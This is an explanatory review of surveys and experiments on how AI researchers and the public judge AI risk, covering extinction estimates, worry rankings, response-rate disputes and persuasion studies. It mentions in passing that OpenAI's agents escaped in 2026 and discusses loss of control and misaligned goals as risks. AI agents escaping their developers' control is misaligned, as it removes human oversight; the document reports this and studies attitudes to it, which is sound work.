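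Between 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the mean probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, even though ChatGPT appeared and Hinton, Bengio and others signed the statement on extinction during that period. The researchers do not seem to have based their estimates simply on the news.

In the December 2024 round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. It is hard to dispute that researchers disagree about the size of the risk, but they agreed much more about what to do. In 2023, 70 per cent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016.

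### Asking for a worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, thought that earlier surveys had hidden the variety of researchers' opinions by asking for predictions, so they did not seek forecasts. They collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them by email. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries. About three-quarters worked in universities or research organisations.

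The best-known result comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team first tried software that sorts texts by topic, but it did not help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 and sorted all the answers by hand, giving each up to three categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

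No single worry dominated. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want and stay under human control, had 4.0 per cent. More researchers worried about hype (5.1 per cent) than about existential risk (3.4).

The 3.4 per cent depends partly on how the coders defined their categories. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems became more capable. The coders put this under disempowerment (1.0 per cent), although the AI Impacts question groups disempowerment with extinction. Another respondent wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was approaching and people were not ready for it in terms of safety, which the coders put under safety (1.6 per cent). The categories for existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment,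 safety, and superintelligent or sentient systems add up to 12 per cent. That is a maximum, because one answer could count in several categories and some answers were not about catastrophe.

A generous regrouping therefore triples the figure but does not change the order. O'Donovan and colleagues also regrouped some answers and found that nearly 25 per cent mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Researchers in 2024 were more worried about how people would use AI than about AI acting by itself.

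The team also compared researchers with the British public, using surveys from 2023. Among researchers, 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Nine per cent of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the public. The two groups agreed much more about particular harms. When given a list of possible bad effects, both most often chose disinformation, the use of personal data without consent and cybercrime. The researchers came from all over the world, but those working in Britain gave much the same answers as the rest.

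Researchers' main worries varied with their expectations about AGI. Fifty-one per cent of respondents thought AGI was inevitable, and about 5 per cent of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who disagreed. Among those who did not think AGI was inevitable, 10 per cent worried most about hype. This makes sense, since someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to fear it and good reason to object to the hype.

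Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of the researchers surveyed rejected developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent favoured it. Support was higher among those who thought AGI inevitable. They may expect both greater benefits and greater harms from a powerful technology, or they may see little point in delaying something that will come anyway.

### Why both results can be true

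A driver asked what bothers her most about her commute may well say the traffic. If she is then asked for the chance that she will one day die in a crash, she can give a number above zero without contradicting herself, because ranking her worries is different from estimating how likely one of them is.

The same could be true of every researcher in the field. Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent but worry most about misinformation, which they can already see happening. AI Impacts would report a median of 5 per cent, and UCL would report that none of them named existential risk. Suppose another 100 researchers put the chance at 0.1 per cent but worry about extinction most, because nothing else would be as bad. AI Impacts would report a median of 0.1 per cent, and UCL would report that all of them named existential risk. Either survey alone would give a misleading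 idea of how afraid the researchers were.

AI Impacts also has evidence that the designs measure different things. In the 2023 survey, it asked some respondents how much concern eleven situations deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation again came first, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79 per cent, then dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses and authoritarian rulers using it to control people, both at 73 per cent. Grace and colleagues also ranked the situations by extreme concern, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful system with badly chosen goals came seventh. So the sample behind the 5 per cent figure also put everyday and political harms ahead of runaway machines, much as the UCL sample did.

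Many researchers who give a 5 per cent chance of extinction don't seem alarmed, though such a risk would be enormous by the standards of any other industry. In the same survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Fifty-five per cent said that other people's concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. When asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the future, 35 per cent chose slower progress and 39 per cent chose faster.

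The UCL survey's open question recorded only one worry from most people, so it also doesn't show that researchers think extinction is impossible. In a 2022 survey that addressed the risk more directly, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36 per cent of 327 language researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is about ten times the share who named existential risk as their top worry in the UCL survey.

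### The teams' criticisms, and the people who did not answer

The two teams have criticised each other in print. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

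The first objection is strong, and Grace and colleagues accept part of it. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. But the complaint about leaving no room is only partly fair, since the eleven situations ranged from unjust bias to loneliness. The UCL team also takes a position on the focus on existential risk. It presents its 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that AI safety gives to "long-term, speculative risks", and recommends that policymakers concentrate on present ones. A survey finding that few researchers put extinction first can't show that the risk is speculative.

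AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey's sampling. It puts the response rate at 4 per cent, while the UCL team gives 7.6 per cent. Both are right, because the higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and the lower one counts the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. On a like-for-like basis, about 5 per cent of the people UCL invited completed its survey, compared with 14 per cent for AI Impacts in 2023. AI Impacts also says the UCL team was not transparent about how it chose its population. This criticism no longer seems fair, because the March 2026 paper names the archive, the subject categories and the dates.

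A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who ignored the invitation would have answered differently from those who replied. When 85 per cent or more do not reply, their missing answers could change the result substantially. For example, if every researcher who ignored the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero.

AI Impacts has tried harder than UCL to check whether this happened. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. If those questions had annoyed unconcerned researchers, many should have quit at that point, but 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end. Women were less likely than men to respond and gave less extreme answers. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they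 gave higher estimates of the risk, so their underrepresentation would make the results too low.

AI safety specialists were probably more likely to take part. Grace reports that a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. She therefore looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5 per cent, so a motivated minority of worried respondents can't have produced the headline result.

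This is good evidence against bias, but the more clearly AI Impacts shows that its respondents had no special interest in the subject, the weaker their estimates become as evidence about the risk itself. One of the answers that placed people in this group was "I can't remember thinking about this." Such a person's estimate of the chance of extinction is barely an expert judgement, even if they have published excellent work on image recognition. The estimates are still good evidence that ordinary AI researchers do not, on the whole, rule out disaster.

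The UCL team did not pay respondents and accepts that people who answer a survey like theirs are unlikely to be perfectly representative. It is hard to say how this would skew the results. People with strong views on the social effects of AI may have been more willing to respond without payment, and they might worry more than average about bias, jobs or extinction.

### Knowledge of safety ideas and concern

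In Field's survey of 111 people, researchers who knew the AI safety literature were more worried than those who didn't. Field asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety, then how far they agreed with statements about the risk. The better they knew "instrumental convergence", the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Only 15 per cent of people who knew "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of those who knew the term less well.

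These results fit Field's suggestion that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but they also fit self-selection, since people who find the arguments silly are unlikely to spend years studying them. Self-selection also affects other AI researchers, since someone who thought that advanced AI would probably kill everyone might avoid a job building it, or resign from one. The calm of people in industry may therefore result as much from who stays there as from what they have learned at work.

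Field's recruitment method adds to the problem. Most of the ten or so safety specialists came from a fellowship that also supported the study, and these specialists knew the terms and were very worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which is fairly weak on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. If the specialists scored two or three points higher than everyone else on the five-step familiarity scale, the difference between their opinions and the rest would be enough to produce a correlation of roughly −0.2 to −0.3, even if knowledge made no difference among the other hundred people.

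In AI Impacts' much larger survey, which did not depend on one fellowship, Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave somewhat higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. The link between engagement and concern is therefore probably real but modest, and a survey can't show whether engagement or concern comes first.

Field ran a small test of whether reading about the risks raises concern. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. The warnings may have raised concern slightly, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers are calm only because nobody has explained the argument to them, since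 reading an excerpt for five minutes is very different from knowing a field, and only 87 people got past the reading.

Unfamiliarity with the subject also does not mean that most researchers dismiss it. In Field's sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including most academics and most people in industry. Since 43 per cent of the sample agreed that the risks are overstated, many respondents must have agreed with both statements. They may think that the risks deserve attention but already get too much.

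### Evidence from 2026

All these surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. AI Impacts and UCL finished collecting answers by the end of 2024, and Field's paper appeared in 2025, so all the respondents answered before OpenAI's agents escaped. The publication dates can be misleading, since a reader who saw the AI Impacts results in September 2026, during the news about Jacob Coxon's resignation, could easily have mistaken them for a reaction to it.

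The surveys also include few of the people who build the most advanced systems. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks these researchers are probably underrepresented, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. Many of the warnings in 2026 came from these people. The surveys can't show whether Coxon's former colleagues share his fears.

Newer evidence is harder to interpret. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from around the world, who answered questions in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the others'. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, evidently the same panel, saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards.

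That 10 per cent resembles the median from AI Impacts but refers to something much less extreme. The panel defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. But the five-year limit makes the estimate more urgent and will allow people to check whether the harm occurred.

The news site Cybernews polled AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 39.2 per cent of respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. About 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to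 be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1 per cent expected it to be bad.

The poll had only 103 respondents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so the majority for slowing or halting could be due to chance. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) presents similar results as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that it had already spread years earlier.

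The poll also does not show that fear of uncontrollable AI has grown since the UCL survey. When Cybernews asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 20.4 per cent chose AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend, roughly five times the share who wrote about alignment and control in the UCL survey. But the Cybernews respondents chose from a few broad answers, which raises the share for each, while the UCL respondents wrote their own answers, which the team sorted into 51 categories. Misuse by people ranked above loss of control in both surveys, and 37.9 per cent chose it in the Cybernews poll.

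## Surveys that compare experts with the public

Three studies have compared AI experts with the public on similar questions. In all three, the public was on average more pessimistic about AI than the experts, mostly because it expected much less good from it. This contradicts the common picture of worried experts and dismissive lay people, but none of the studies looked separately at the AI safety specialists behind the best-known warnings.

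### Pew's two surveys

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) compares answers from 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with answers from 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October. The adults came from a panel that Pew Research Center recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the population. The experts lived in the United States, had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences, and confirmed that their work involved AI. There is no census of AI experts to weight the expert sample against, so its results represent only the experts who replied.

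The percentages below also come from two chapters of the same study, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) and Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| AI will be bad for the United States over 20 years | 15 | 35 |
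| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47 | 11 |
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| AI will be good for the economy | 69 | 21 |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73 | 23 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39 | 64 |
| AI will cause major harm to humans | 20 | 35 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70 | 66 |
| Government regulation will not go far enough | 56 | about 60 |

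Pew came closest to asking about catastrophe in its question about major harm, though respondents could have been thinking of anything from mass unemployment to extinction. Forty-six per cent of experts thought such harm unlikely, compared with 18 per cent of the public.

Experts were more optimistic than the public within each sex, so the gap arose not only because most of the experts were men, who are more optimistic about AI in both groups. Among men, 63 per cent of experts and 22 per cent of the public expected AI to be good for the country. Among women, the figures were 36 and 12 per cent. The 21 conferences included some on ethics and social science, so Pew did not survey only people who build AI.

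The disagreement about jobs is more complicated than the table suggests. When Pew asked about particular occupations, 73 per cent of each group expected fewer cashiers, and the experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62 against 33 per cent) and lawyers (38 against 23 per cent). But a third of the experts thought AI would make little difference to the total number of jobs, and 19 per cent expected more. Many of them seem to think that other work will replace the jobs lost to AI. One of the 30 experts Pew interviewed disagreed, and guessed that there would be ten new jobs for every thousand lost.

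Experts were also at least as worried as the public about what AI might do to politics. Sixty-one per cent of them thought it would harm elections, compared with 50 per cent of the public.

Experts and the public agreed most closely about the oversight of AI. Most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively (53 per cent of experts and 62 per cent of the public) or that companies would develop it responsibly (55 and 59 per cent). Among the experts, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39 per cent of those in business. An expert's optimism about AI is therefore poor evidence that the expert wants it left unregulated.

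### Seeing risks and seeing benefits

A question that makes people choose between excitement and concern cannot distinguish someone who sees great dangers and great benefits from someone who sees little of either. In a 2025 study, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard avoided this problem by sorting 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

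| Profile | AI scientists (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Ambivalent | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

"Ambivalent" people saw both high risks and high benefits. The quarter of the public labelled "sceptical" were almost certainly sceptical about AI itself, seeing considerable risk and little benefit. O'Donovan and colleagues define only "ambivalent", but the profiles describe perceived risks and benefits, and no other profile fits people who see mainly risks. In arguments about extinction, by contrast, a sceptic is usually someone who doubts the danger. In an earlier study, *Whose AI?*, Bao, Krause and colleagues sorted 2,700 Americans in a similar way and called the group that thought the risks outweighed the benefits "negative".

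If that reading is right, the people who saw high risks are the ambivalent and the sceptical, who together make up 50.4 per cent of the scientists and 46.5 per cent of the public. Those who saw high benefits are the positive and the ambivalent, who together make up 61.5 per cent of the scientists but only 25.6 per cent of the public. The scientists were much more hopeful than the public, but about as likely to see high risks. British polls found a similar gap in hopefulness, with 36 per cent of the public but fewer than 1 per cent of O'Donovan's researchers saying that AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives.

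Researchers partly choose how to name and divide such groups, so the sums are only a rough guide. Only 8 per cent of the scientists invited took part, and they answered in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### How much each group lets risk count

People can agree about how risky and useful a technology is and still disagree about whether they want it. A team at RWTH Aachen University in Germany tried to measure this in *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The paper appeared in a journal in April 2026, but a preprint had been public since 2024. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost.

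For the preprint *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 things AI might do within ten years, such as driving cars, dividing society or destroying humanity. Each person rated 15 of these, chosen at random, on how likely, risky and useful each was and how good or bad it would be overall. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

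On average, the experts thought the developments were more likely (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5) than the public did. The experts' overall valuation was −4 and the public's was −20, so even the experts were not enthusiastic about the developments as a whole.

Brauner and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how much one rating changes with another while a third stays the same, to work out how each group's overall valuation depended on risk and benefit:

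- Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit
- Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Suppose two people see the same benefit in AI, but one sees 20 points more risk. The formula predicts that this person will value AI about 4 points less than the other if both are experts, and about 7 points less if both are members of the public. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts, and about twice as much for the public.

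Petrova emphasises this difference in weighting, but it does little to explain why the public's average valuation was lower. Putting the public's average risk and benefit scores into the experts' formula gives about −20, the same as the public's actual valuation. The gap in the averages therefore comes almost entirely from differences in the risks and benefits the two groups perceived. With either formula, the public's lower estimate of the benefits accounts for more than 70 per cent of the gap. As in Bao's profiles, the two groups differed most over AI's benefits.

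Petrova also writes that citizens had high expectations of existential threats, but this is true of only some of the threats. The public scored "destroys humanity" at −20 for likelihood, on the unlikely side of the scale, and the experts scored it at −76. The public thought it rather likely (+18) that humans would lose control of AI, while the experts thought it rather unlikely (−24). These scores are positions on a scale, not probabilities.

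There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any single item. Only about 25 experts rated each one, and the experts came mainly from the team's own contacts and from published lists of authors and speakers. Most people finished in about ten minutes, giving several ratings a minute. The results show some signs of haste, since the public rated AI supervising people's private lives as worse than AI destroying humanity (−51 against −43). The team says it captured quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements. It also says the differences between the groups were generally small, and the phrase "radically different" comes from PsyPost.

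### Dread, unfamiliarity and values

Experts and lay people disagreed about risk long before the current debate about AI. Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on how risky they were and on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. The answers fell into two broad dimensions. Hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly scored high on dread, while those that were new, invisible or slow to show their effects scored high on unfamiliarity.

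Lay people's judgements of risk closely followed how much they dreaded a hazard, while experts' judgements were closer to the number of deaths they expected it to cause in a year. In one study, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, and experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic's account fits public opinion about AI well. A machine takeover would be about as dreadful and uncontrollable as a hazard can be, and few people understand how the machines work. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Eileen Yam of Pew in September 2025, attributes public apprehension partly to a fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Brauner's German respondents also rated loss of control as one of the riskier items on the list.

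The account explains the experts' views less well. Slovic's experts could consult accident records, but no such records exist for AI takeover, so any estimate of its expected harm starts from a guess. If the median researcher's 5 per cent in the 2023 AI Impacts survey meant extinction, the expected number of deaths would be about 400 million. A researcher who gives that answer and remains relaxed is not judging AI by expected deaths. Brauner and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that working with AI every day may have made it seem less threatening to experts.

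Slovic largely agreed with the common argument that lay judgements of risk also contain values that a count of expected deaths leaves out, so the public's disagreement with experts need not be merely emotional. People may reasonably care whether those exposed to a danger agreed to it, whether the same people benefit, and whether anyone needed the technology. Brauner and colleagues cite research on nuclear waste in which attitudes and moral values shaped perceived risk more than knowledge did. They also cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, the opposite of what one would expect if the fear came from ignorance.

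In one survey, experts and the public gave fairly similar scores for how likely AI was to destroy many jobs, and for how risky that would be. But the public valued the prospect at −34 and the experts at +3. Teaching the public more about neural networks would probably not remove that difference, because the two groups already largely agree on what will happen. An academic may think of dull work disappearing, while a cashier may think about how she would pay her rent. The experts' rating also reflects their values, and perhaps self-interest, since 76 per cent of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public.

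Trust also affects how risky a technology seems. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that American adults rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. People who think those in charge of a technology are careless have a reason to worry about it even if they know nothing about how it works.

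This objection is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether people will lose control of AI within ten years, than for questions that are largely about values, such as whether job losses are acceptable. The public and the experts in the German study cannot both be right about losing control of AI, and respecting the public's values does not make its prediction more accurate.

### The specialists who warn of extinction

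The specialists who warn of extinction differ from both the average expert and the average member of the public. The few such specialists in Field's survey were far more worried about catastrophe than the academics and people in industry. The public shares the specialists' general mood more than most researchers do, but it worries about different things. Pew's respondents were highly concerned about jobs, false information and the loss of human contact, and in 2026 polls Americans feared people misusing AI more than AI acting by itself. Many specialists think machine takeover deserves attention before these harms, partly because they expect very capable systems sooner.

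The common picture of worried experts and a dismissive public probably comes from comparing the most worried experts with the least worried lay people, and neither group is typical. A lay person who dismisses the idea that AI could cause human extinction may well agree with the average AI researcher on that point, but is likely to be less hopeful than the researcher about AI's other effects.

All three comparisons predate the incidents and resignations of 2026. The public results held up at least until June of that year, when Pew's figures for concern and excitement had barely changed since 2024. Nobody has repeated the expert surveys on a similar scale. The share of experts who are more concerned than excited would have to more than triple to match the public's. That seems unlikely, because in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026 AI researchers still expected more good than bad from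 AI in the long run. The public is therefore probably still more pessimistic than experts, but the gap may be much narrower than the one Pew measured in 2024.

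## Experiments on what changes people's minds

People who answer a poll about AI have already read the news and watched films, and some have heard experts argue. The poll can't show which of these affected their opinions, but an experiment can, because researchers randomly assign what each participant sees.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics often complain that extinction warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

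In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, another read about immediate risks, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

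The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance after accounting for the large number of comparisons the researchers made.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
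| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The third experiment also measured this belief on a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 points could have been due to chance.

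The results on distraction are less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a drop that is consistent with distraction and narrowly missed statistical significance. But the same people rated those harms as more likely, and neither result appeared in the larger third experiment. Judging by its published significance levels, the third experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales unlikely. Reading headlines about existential risk therefore probably doesn't have a large distraction effect, though it could have a very small one.

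In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. People seem to give high ratings to anything that sounds serious, and a scale that ends at 10 can't show how much worse extinction would be. This seems a more likely explanation for the similar impact ratings than a belief that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than biased software or misinformation.

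Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, and the paper reports no follow-up, so the quarter-point rise may not have lasted until the next day. Years of such headlines might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing them.

The experiment also gave people extra headlines without taking any away. Newspapers have limited front-page space, and a regulator who hires staff to study AI takeover may have fewer to study discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention, which experiments on individual readers cannot settle.

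### Which messages people prefer

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about messages that might lead them to sign a petition or contact their representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and the least compelling in each set.

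Jobs were the most effective topic on average, and children were also an effective topic. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and his colleagues take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The survey measured which messages people preferred to others. It did not measure concern or action, although the paper concludes that such abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". Readers can prefer a message about children and still be alarmed by one about abstract risks. Hoes and Gilardi's participants became slightly more concerned about existential harm after reading about it. No one checked whether the people who chose the messages about jobs went on to sign anything. In the paper's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected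 them with political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message could pull down the theme's average. Mental health would have scored about average without a line about an AI therapist that did poorly. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, but the wording probably doesn't fully explain why the theme came last in so many groups.

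Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test can't distinguish between them or rule out the simpler explanation that most people think extinction is unlikely.

### Films and "killer robots"

People who dismiss fear of AI often say that it comes from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested a version of this claim about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In their experiment, described on the politics site Good Authority, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans answered questions about such weapons and said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included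 several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when they answered the questions about weapons.

The order of the questions made no significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, but answering the film questions first increased opposition only among the keenest fans. Good Authority calls this effect strong but gives no figure, and the experiment did not measure how long it lasted.

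Young and Carpenter tested the effect of reminding people of films, which is much weaker than the effect of watching one, so their experiment doesn't quite show that films have no measurable effect on most people's attitudes to such weapons, as they infer. If decades of *Terminator* films had made everybody equally nervous, both halves of the sample would have been nervous and the order of the questions would still have made no difference. The result for fans is also partly a correlation, because Young and Carpenter didn't randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched. People who already worry about machines may seek out films about them.

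The experiment is better evidence against the narrower claim that campaigners frighten the public with the phrase "killer robots". Carpenter had earlier found that support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether the question called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons. She concluded that people fear the weapons themselves and that the label adds little.

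Framing can still have an effect. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support for autonomous weapons rises when the question presents them as more necessary. The two findings are compatible because hearing that a weapon is necessary gives people a new reason to accept it, while the term "killer robot" adds no information to "fully autonomous weapon".

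Psychologists have also assigned people to watch a full-length film, which is closer to what critics of Hollywood have in mind. People who saw a film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who saw a different film, and those with a clearer understanding tended to be more open to them. The critics would expect the opposite, though a sympathetic robot is very different from Skynet. Later surveys have found that watching science fiction predicts attitudes to AI, but they don't show which causes which.

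### Messages from experts

Many studies on climate change suggest that people change their minds when they learn that scientists agree. In the "gateway belief" model, someone who hears about the agreement first raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. The higher estimate makes them more inclined to believe that climate change is real, caused by people and worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for action.

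Experiments have firmly established that telling people how many experts agree corrects their estimates of that agreement. In 2015, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that people were causing climate change. Participants' estimates of the agreement rose by about 13 points, but their own beliefs and worries changed much less. In a 27-country experiment published in 2024, the message corrected people's estimates and slightly strengthened their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but did not increase their support for public action.

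Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, has been among the main critics of this model. In 2011, he and two colleagues published an experiment that suggests why announcing a consensus may not end an argument. They showed about 1,500 Americans fictional authors who had written books on climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. Each author had excellent credentials, including a doctorate and a professorship at leading universities, but the researchers randomly varied whether the author's book described the risk as high or low. They then asked participants whether each author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

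Whether participants considered a scientist an expert depended heavily on whether his conclusion suited their values. When a climate scientist said the risk was high, people with egalitarian and communal values were more than 50 percentage points likelier to call him an expert than people with individualist and hierarchical values. When a scientist with the same credentials said the risk was low, the individualists were more likely to accept him. Both sides could therefore sincerely say they followed the experts, since each counted mainly the experts who agreed with it.

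Kahan's result may apply less to AI, because existential risk from AI has only recently become a partisan issue. But liberals have become more worried about it than conservatives since 2023, so people may soon judge a scientist's warning about AI by which party it seems to help. Kahan's participants also judged each author from a short profile and an excerpt, so the experiment did not test how people respond to a trusted doctor or to someone whose work they have long known.

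Experiments that vary who delivers a warning about AI seem scarce. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) tests the gateway model on AI, but with a message about AI's benefits. In two experiments, people who read about scientific agreement thought that more scientists agreed. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI, more hope, and more support for AI research. These associations are less certain evidence of cause than the message's effect on perceived agreement, because the researchers could randomly assign the message but not the hope.

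Campaigners would find it harder to say truthfully that scientists agree on the danger of AI, because AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely. Campaigners could say that most of these researchers want society to prioritize AI safety research more, but this message is less striking than 97 per cent agreement about a fact.

One small test suggests that appeals to expert opinion may not work well. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an AI Impacts survey of about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments (one of them a control), and then estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all. The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting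 out of control, while arguments about dangerous new artificial agents did less well.

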